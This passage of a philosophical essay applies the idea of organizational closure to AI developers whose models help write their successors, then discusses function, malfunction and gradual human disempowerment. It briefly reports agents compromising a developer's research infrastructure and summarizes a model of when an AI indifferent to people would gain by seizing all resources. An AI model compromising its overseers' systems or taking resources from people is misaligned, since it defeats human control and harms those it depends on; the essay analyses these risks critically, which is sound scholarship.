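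In earlier writings Renn proposed the name *ergosphere*, from the Greek for work, to stress that human labour can still change the system's direction. He now accepts the word "technosphere" but wants to redefine it to keep this point. He agrees with Haff that the system organizes itself. In his description, it renews or exchanges its human and technical components under the control of social and technological structures that tend to outlast those components. This is close to closure of constraints, provided the components also maintain the structures. He adds that the structures can change gradually or break down, so the system is not guaranteed to last.

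A closed system can contain people who make choices, so the critics' objection doesn't refute closure, but it shows how much a finding of closure could leave out. The rule of provision requires only that the technosphere support *most* people. If a fertilizer company stopped supplying a poor region because richer customers paid more, the global system might go on maintaining itself while people in that region starved. A list of which roles maintain which others would at least show that those people had lost their supplier and identify the company.

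Jonathan Donges, Wolfgang Lucht and colleagues (2017) treat society and technology as coevolving, each changing in response to the other. Their account leaves more room for human aims than Haff's, and Mendes quotes their objection that Haff's perspective seems incompatible with the humanistic view behind the UN's sustainable development goals. But coevolution isn't enough for closure, which requires the parts to maintain each other. Cheetahs and gazelles, for example, have probably both become faster in response to each other, but cheetahs don't help keep gazelles alive.

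Haff replies that a detached, physical view shows which goals people can achieve. The limit that worries him most concerns energy. He thinks improving people's lives and protecting them from disasters requires using energy at an ever-increasing rate, but that no system can do this indefinitely. Side effects such as climate change and new pathogens may eventually arrive faster than people can adapt. If so, people would be unable to do the work the technosphere depends on, and it would fall apart. This is a plausible account of how closure might end, but his premise that well-being always needs more energy is open to question, since an insulated house can be warmer while using less.

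His argument that people can't control the technosphere rests on Ashby's idea that a regulator needs enough variety to match what it regulates. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could steer all of it at once, but people can still change parts of it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and manufacturers later made refrigerators without them.

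## AI developers whose models help build their successors

Nobody has traced which parts of the technosphere maintain which others. This should be easier for a company that develops AI models, and such companies have begun to publish figures about their own work. Unlike the kettle firm's products, their models help to make the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May. Anthropic thinks AI systems might eventually develop their successors unaided. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company's suggestion that each new version of Claude "could be built by the version before it".

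Making a replacement is different from maintaining a system, even if Kant's objection that a watch does not make other watches would seem not to apply to a series of models that built its own replacements.

### Work, need and maintenance

Discussions of the subject often run three claims together:

- A model does some of the work on its successor.
- The company could not make the successor without that work.
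- The successor helps to maintain whatever did the work.

A loop closes only if the successor helps maintain whatever produced it. A retiring plumber may train the apprentice who replaces her, and she may be the only person at her firm who could. The apprentice still does nothing to maintain the plumber, though he may well help maintain the firm.

Good evidence shows that models do some of the work of building their successors, but it is less clear that companies need them to. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, by which time the company had already built several generations of Claude. People can therefore build a capable model with little help from earlier ones, though they would presumably build today's models more slowly.

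A company can also come to need its models because its staff get out of practice. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

A part can have a function without being indispensable, as eyes do, so whether a company could still build models without help from its existing ones matters less for closure than it might seem.

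### From one model to the next

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. They stay the same while the model writes a program, so they count as a constraint on that work. Unlike a pump, they don't wear out, because an exact copy is as good as the original. Companies usually retire a model because they have a better one.

A successor is often the reason its predecessor goes out of use. Claude Opus 4.7 may have helped build Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.8 does nothing to keep Opus 4.7 in service, so there is no loop if we treat single models as the parts.

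Any loop has to run through something that outlasts a single model. One candidate is the lineage, in which successive models fill the position of current model, as successive workers fill a job at the waterworks. But a lineage has no chips or electricity of its own, so the company is a better candidate for the whole system, with the current model as one of its parts. Helping to make the next model is then an ordinary function within the company, like the old lathe's function in the town, rather than a cross-generation function.

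A closed pair is easy to find if we count positions, such as "current model", instead of single models. The current model writes much of the training code, and that code acts on the run that produces the next model's weights, so each directly helps to maintain the other. The pair is only part of a system, as a heart and lungs are only part of a body, so we also need to ask how much else of what a model needs belongs with the pair.

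How much a model passes on to its successor depends on the work it did. If Claude makes a training program run faster without changing its results, the successor would be much the same as if another model had done the job. But if Claude writes the text that the successor learns from, Claude's habits could turn up in the successor. Anthropic worries that rare faults in today's models could compound in this way as models help build later ones.

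### What a line of models needs

The time scales in this table are rough:

| Need | Who maintains it now | When it needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Models and engineers | Daily |
| Data | Staff, models, outside suppliers | With each new model |
| Training runs | Researchers and models | Every few weeks or months |
| Evaluation | Researchers, models, outside testers | Every year or two |
| Weights | The company, by training a new model | Every few months |
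| Chips | Chip designers, chip factories, memory makers | Every several years |
| Data centres | Builders and technicians | Years for equipment, decades for buildings |
| Power | Utilities and grid crews | Constantly, and decades for power stations |
| Money | Customers and investors | Every few months or years |
| Staff | Pay, training, food, housing | Over years |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | At any time |

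Evaluations need renewing because models become too capable for existing tests to measure their progress. Scores on SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real software faults, rose from very low to nearly perfect in two years. CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published research, stopped being a useful test fifteen months after models first scored about a fifth of the available marks.

Some rows must be restated in terms of processes and constraints before we can apply the closure test. A training run is a process, and its constraints include code, data and chips. Developers use up electricity and money, so the constraints in those rows are the power grid and the customers and investors who keep paying.

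### What the developers count

Most figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the developers themselves, and each measures something different. Anthropic can attribute 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. It considers this figure conservative, partly because software automatically generates some of the remaining lines. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

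In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic suspects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, thought that a staff survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and the way it framed them.

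OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Eight hours of running time count as one agent-workday, and by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By this measure, an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that spends a day finding a serious fault.

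OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. This might understate their part in planning, since a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

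In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at AL4 in 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, and none was at AL5.

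Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and it used its own models to make the ratings. Those models might be too generous to Claude. Also, 26% of the work could contribute much more or less than 26% of the improvement in the next model. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which may let outsiders check such figures in future. In October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still used the September figure. It also reported that Ben Horowitz, a technology investor, thought four conditions for models to build improved successors remained unmet.

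The closure test requires only that a model make a real contribution to something that lasts, so the exact percentages matter little. Claude's contribution to Anthropic's code clearly qualifies. Agents also do maintenance in the everyday sense. OpenAI's researchers say agents excel at repairing faults in the company's research systems, and one team that used to help colleagues with their experiments has stopped holding office hours.

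### Choosing what to try

Models do best when someone else has set the goal. After each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a small training program without failing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was and do not apply to real training.

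In a longer project, Claude agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

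Anthropic also tested its models' judgement at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. Another Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, compared the researcher's next step with the one a model suggested. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore help catch researchers' mistakes without having better judgement than researchers overall.

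Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They took questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled the engineering almost unaided, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

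Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults.

The evidence comes from only five runs, two of them pilots, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, models could do most of the work on their successors without writing a paper that a good conference would accept.

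The results matter less for closure, because people can choose the direction of a closed system, as the kettle firm's directors do. But the agents' failures show that the lineage still needs researchers as well as engineers.

### Whether the loop can speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if human labour and computing power stayed fixed. In their model, better AI leads to more effective research, which leads to more efficient training methods, which lead to better AI. They measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

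return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of training methods on AI > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1. With AI capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the estimated effect of training methods is about 6.5. The effect of AI on research therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

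To estimate the actual effect, they note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. They assume that AI made little difference to productivity then, and that it now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff estimated. Since 4 to the power of 1/16 is about 1.09, each point would have added about 9%. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, well short of 1.

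The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think each recent point has added more than earlier ones did. If the whole gain had come with the last nine points, each would have added about 17%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

This result concerns whether progress accelerates, not whether the system maintains itself. An adult elephant maintains itself without growing, and a company could keep replacing its models even if each was only slightly better than the last. A product below 1 means that progress would slow if labour and computing stayed fixed, but it does not mean that the system would stop maintaining itself. A product above 1 would not establish closure either, because the calculation assumes a fixed supply of computing power and does not account for who replaces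 the chips.

### Chips, power and money

Replacing the chips takes a long chain of suppliers. Most advanced processors come from factories in Taiwan, which depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the circuits. The processors also need very fast memory, nearly all of which is made by three companies. The data centres that house the processors need transformers, cooling equipment and a grid connection. Anthropic accepts that chip production or grid expansion could limit progress more than the models' abilities do.

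This chain is easy to overlook because chips last longer than models stay current. Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months, and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year. If all its suppliers closed, it would replace its model twice in the next year and still have 90% of its chips. Someone who looked only at that year might think the system could renew itself. After seven years, it would have replaced its model fourteen times, but fewer than half of its chips would still work.

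Developers help maintain their suppliers by paying them. One developer may matter little to a chip factory with many customers, but the largest developers together matter a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year, and factories would hardly expand so fast without the developers' orders. The AI industry and its chip suppliers together are therefore a better candidate for closure than a single developer. Electricity grids have millions of other customers and existed long before language models, so they are more like the courts in the kettle firm's case.

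Models contribute to all this mainly through the fees customers pay to use them, which the company spends on chips, power and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, but do not yet have the figures to calculate its strength. Revenue at AI companies has grown around threefold a year, but outside investors still finance most of what the developers spend because they expect future models to earn much more. As with Kant's house and its rent, the loop depends on someone's expectation of income, and it could break if investors changed their minds, even if every machine was working perfectly.

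An industry run by machines alone would also need them to mine, refine, build and repair, including repairing the repair machines. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a factory on the Moon that would copy itself using lunar soil. The group thought the factory could make most of its own parts but expected people to keep sending some small, intricate ones, such as microelectronics. This exception matters for AI, which depends on microelectronics above all. The study is old and nobody has built the factory, so it is better evidence of which parts are hard to make than of how long they will remain so.

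Anthropic thinks capable robots might follow quickly once AI systems can improve themselves, but it says self-improvement alone does not imply an immediate change in industrial production. Even a laboratory with no human researchers would therefore still depend on miners, chip technicians and electricians.

### Decisions that stop the work

Developers also depend on permission, which people can withdraw much faster than chips wear out. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

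People inside the companies can stop the work too. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. People there still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

None of this rules out closure, just as the registrar's power over the kettle firm does not. But it means that any list of what the lineage depends on has to include managers and officials as well as engineers.

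### Whether a language model is autonomous

Some theorists who define autonomy by self-production deny that language models are autonomous. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that a language model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024) that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals come from somebody else.

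They seem right about single models. A model does not rebuild its weights by answering a question, and people choose what to train it for. But a model could have an intrinsic function in a company without being autonomous, as a heart does in a body.

Another view is that the autonomous system consists of people and models together. Barandiaran and Almendros partly agree, since they think working with a language model can change a person's agency more deeply than earlier tools did. The organizational account gives this view some support, because people and models at a company help to maintain each other. But they would maintain each other even if all of the system's goals came from the people.

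Automating all of the research would weaken only part of the case against autonomy. Earlier models would then have written everything that went into later ones, so in one sense the lineage would be the product of its own activity. Jaeger could still reply that other people manufacture the hardware. Full automation might also split the company into a closed set of people and a closed set of software, as it seemed to do to the town with the waterworks.

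### A verdict for each need

If we allow indirect dependence, an AI developer and its current model probably belong to one closed system. The model helps write the code for its successor, and customers pay to use it. Their payments help keep the staff who train the next model. If so, the model has an intrinsic function in the company for much the same reason as the kettle firm's presses do, though the loop is less secure while investors cover so much of the cost. The lineage of models is not closed on its own, because it cannot replace its own chips or staff.

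| Need | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Code | Inside the loop. Models write most of it at Anthropic, and people direct and review the work. |
| Data | Probably inside, but developers publish too little to tell how much models contribute. |
| Training runs | Partly inside. Agents monitor and repair them, but people decide whether they continue. |
| Evaluation | Partly inside. Models review code and judge results, but people set the standards. |
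| Weights | Inside, if we count the position of current model and not any single model. |
| Chips | Outside a single developer's loop, but perhaps inside the whole industry's. |
| Data centres | Mostly outside. Developers pay for them, but builders and technicians have other customers. |
| Power | Outside. Grids would continue without AI developers. |
| Money | Partly inside. Customers pay for the models, but investors finance most of the spending. |
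| Staff | Inside, indirectly. Models help to earn their pay, but may also leave them out of practice. |
| Legal permission | Mostly outside. Staff can follow the rules and lobby, but governments decide. |

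## What a closed system would mean for the machines and people in it

If an AI developer and its current model belong to one closed system, the model has an intrinsic function there, just as the pump does in the town. It is tempting to conclude that these machines now work for their own sake. The reasoning might go like this:

1. The pump has the function of supplying water.
2. It has this function whatever anyone wants.
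3. So supplying water is the pump's own end.

Step 3 doesn't follow. The pump's function is intrinsic to the town, because it depends on what the pump does for the system that maintains it. If we replace "pump" and "water" with "heart" and "blood", the first two steps remain true, but a heart has no ends, so a surgeon who moves it into another body frustrates none.

The gain for the machine is therefore modest, in that we can say what it is for without asking its designer and that it has failed without asking its users.

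A machine can be goal-directed without being part of a closed system. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) calls something goal-directed if it corrects its course when something gets in the way and can reach the same result by different routes. A heat-seeking missile does both, although it maintains nothing and destroys itself. A water main may have a function in the town, but it does neither. An AI agent that tries a second repair after the first one fails is goal-directed in this sense. The paper reserves intentions for people and other animals. Showing that an AI system has them too would require evidence about how that system works internally, which a list of who maintains what doesn't provide.

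### An app that keeps people scrolling

A machine's function in a system can also differ from what its users want. Suppose a company offers a free messaging app, which people install to write to their friends. The company puts short videos between the messages and sells advertising beside them, and many users stay twenty minutes longer than they meant to. They might well call this a fault in the app.

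It probably doesn't, according to a theory the philosopher Clint Hurshman proposed in 2023. Hurshman holds that an artifact's function is the set of its effects that help its kind persist. If the company would close the app without the advertising income, holding people's attention is part of the app's function. So is carrying messages, because users would leave if the app stopped doing that.

Hurshman defends the theory by arguing that claims about function guide what people do when a technology has effects they dislike. Users who think the scrolling is a fault will report it and wait for a repair, but the company has no reason to repair something that funds the app. Users would do better to change what keeps the app going, perhaps by paying for a subscription or pressing for a law on advertising. If subscriptions replaced the advertising, holding attention could stop being one of the app's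 functions even before anyone changed the code.

Whether the app depends on attention is an empirical question, since the company might keep running it at a loss because it brings in customers for other products. If the advertising pays the engineers who maintain the app, the organizational account gives much the same answer as Hurshman's, but it also requires a self-maintaining system. Hurshman's theory doesn't, so the app could have this function even if the company failed the closure test.

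Other theories give intentions a larger part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard definition of an artifact is an object that someone makes intentionally for a purpose, which suggests that the maker decides what it is for. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* only partly accepts this. In its clearest cases of function, people have reproduced a type of object partly because it has a certain effect, and someone with control over the object intends it to have that effect.

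A hammer meets both conditions when it drives nails. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity without anyone intending it to, and that effect meets only the first condition. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the second, because it can't do what its owner hopes. Artiga thinks either condition alone is enough for a function, though a marginal one. In the app, holding attention meets both conditions, because the company intends it. But Artiga treats cases in which designers and users intend different things as less central, so carrying messages is the more central function.

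Beth Preston separates two kinds of function that Artiga combines. As Artiga describes Preston's view, an artifact can have one kind of function from its history of reproduction and another from what it now contributes to some larger system. Artiga objects that a hammer then has two functions, both of them driving nails. This seems a minor problem, because the two functions often differ. If nurses use the app to arrange their shifts, it has a role in running the hospital, but that isn't why it exists. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa would call this a *role function* of the app, not a *proper function*.

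Finding that a system is closed therefore identifies one function among several. The nurses are not wrong to ignore the function that keeps the app in business.

### The engineer who malfunctions

The townspeople are also constraints, so on the organizational account they have functions too. An engineer's function is to keep the pump running. If she falls ill or goes on strike, she is malfunctioning, much like the "broken parts" in Haff's technosphere. If she tells a newspaper that the waterworks has been poisoning a village downstream, and a court closes the works, then by the system's standard she has failed far worse than a colleague who slept through his shift.

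Sociologists can talk about people's functions without this problem. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that every official in a bureaucracy has a role function, but that role functions depend on what the researcher has chosen to explain. Organizational theorists can't let functions depend on the researcher's choice, because they want functions to be facts about the system.

They can reply that the standard has no moral authority. It covers what has to happen for the waterworks to continue, but not whether the waterworks should continue. The engineer can therefore malfunction by that standard and still do the right thing. Critics of Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist who compared societies to self-regulating organisms, accused him of defending the status quo. But as Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out, some Marxists have also argued that the state's function is to keep capitalism going,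 and they didn't mean it as praise.

This reply raises a problem, because organizational theorists like to say that a stopped heart *ought* to be pumping. The same "ought" applies harmlessly to the engineer if they mean only that the animal will otherwise die. If they mean more, they have to explain why it doesn't apply to her.

A different reply is that people maintain themselves and have ends apart from the whole. A heart soon dies outside a body, but an engineer who resigns can go home and look for other work. The function belongs to her post, so the waterworks may suffer when she leaves, but nothing is wrong with her. This reply works well for a city with hundreds of engineers, but less well for the village's only engineer, who is not a closed system by herself under the rule of maximal closure. She plainly still has ends of her own. Having ends therefore can't depend on whether a person's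 body counts as closed, and the closure test can't be used to identify who has them.

Someone could instead reject the claim that towns are closed because it implies that a striking engineer is malfunctioning. Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa reject the self-maintaining notion of function for sociology on other grounds. They say the things sociologists study are not bounded living organisms and don't cease to exist when someone tampers with their parts. That is a good reason to distrust claims about what "society" or "capitalism" needs. The argument is weaker for a waterworks, because we can list its constraints. Organisms can also survive damage to their parts, as when an animal loses an eye.

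The consequence alone doesn't refute closure either. Once "malfunction" implies no blame, it means only that the town's water depends on the engineer's work. The town does depend on that work, which is why a strike can succeed.

### When a system needs people less

Being needed also protects people, because a town that let its engineers starve would soon have no water. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It says that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they have relied on human labour and thought. States needed taxpayers and clerks, as well as soldiers, who could refuse orders, and this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights.

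If AI systems do this work instead, the second reason weakens. So does the first, since workers whom a machine can replace have little to gain by striking. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company may replace its staff only because its rivals have done so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible end state in which people still vote and hold formal authority but have lost the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions.

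Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. The governments of these states rely on income such as oil revenue, and they are less answerable to citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Every rentier state also still needs human police and officials, so there is not yet an example of a state that can run without people.

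A system can persist while its dependence on people falls, and the closure test can miss this change. A waterworks might go from three hundred engineers to thirty, then to three, and pass the test each time. If the machines took over all the repairs, people would still drink the water, and they and their institutions would still maintain each other, but the machines would keep running if everyone left.

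*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models how far this can go before exchange stops protecting people. In the model, people get a share *x* of all resources and AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. Measured as a fraction of its maximum output, an AI that doesn't care about people can produce θ by taking everything, or 1 − *x* by leaving people their share and working with their help. It does better by cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ.

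Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a fifth of them to be as well off as they were before AI. Assume that a fifth is also enough to keep them working. If θ is 0.5, giving people any share between 20% and 50% leaves both sides better off. If θ is 0.9, the AI gains only if it gives up less than 10%, so no share benefits both. This result doesn't depend on how much the AI can produce in total.

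Mohseni concludes that without such a share, people stay as well off as before only if they can impose large enough costs on the AI or if it cares enough about them. The model assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, but new kinds of work for people might keep it dependent on them. Mohseni also cites Barnett, who argues the opposite, that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. Barnett may be right, but such an AI could still compete with people for land and energy.

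### Owners, opponents and repairers

In one of several criticisms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the capital, receive the income from it, and be able to tax whatever AI systems earn. On this view, the risk is either that AI systems don't do what their owners want or that a few owners end up with most of the power. Its rough guess is that *all* humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

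This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no capital could still lose it. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their ownership. If machines did that work too, owners would depend on the machines continuing to obey them. Defenders of the original argument add that organizations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI, so AI might faithfully serve organizations that no longer serve people.

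Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that such changes would probably provoke, perhaps well before the technology arrived. History partly supports this objection. But people resist most effectively while others still need their work, so a movement that formed after the last engineer had left would have much less power than an earlier one.

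It is also unclear whether the dependence on people would fall. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that lasting institutions need people who can understand, repair and govern their systems. If the kettle firm stopped taking apprentices, it would eventually run short of such people. AI developers might too if they stopped training researchers, since their agents still depend on researchers to choose what to try.

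To detect disempowerment early, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would measure how much work people had handed over, but not whether people could take it back or whether the machines could keep running without them. Finding that out would require observing what happens when people stop working for long enough that the machines need repair.
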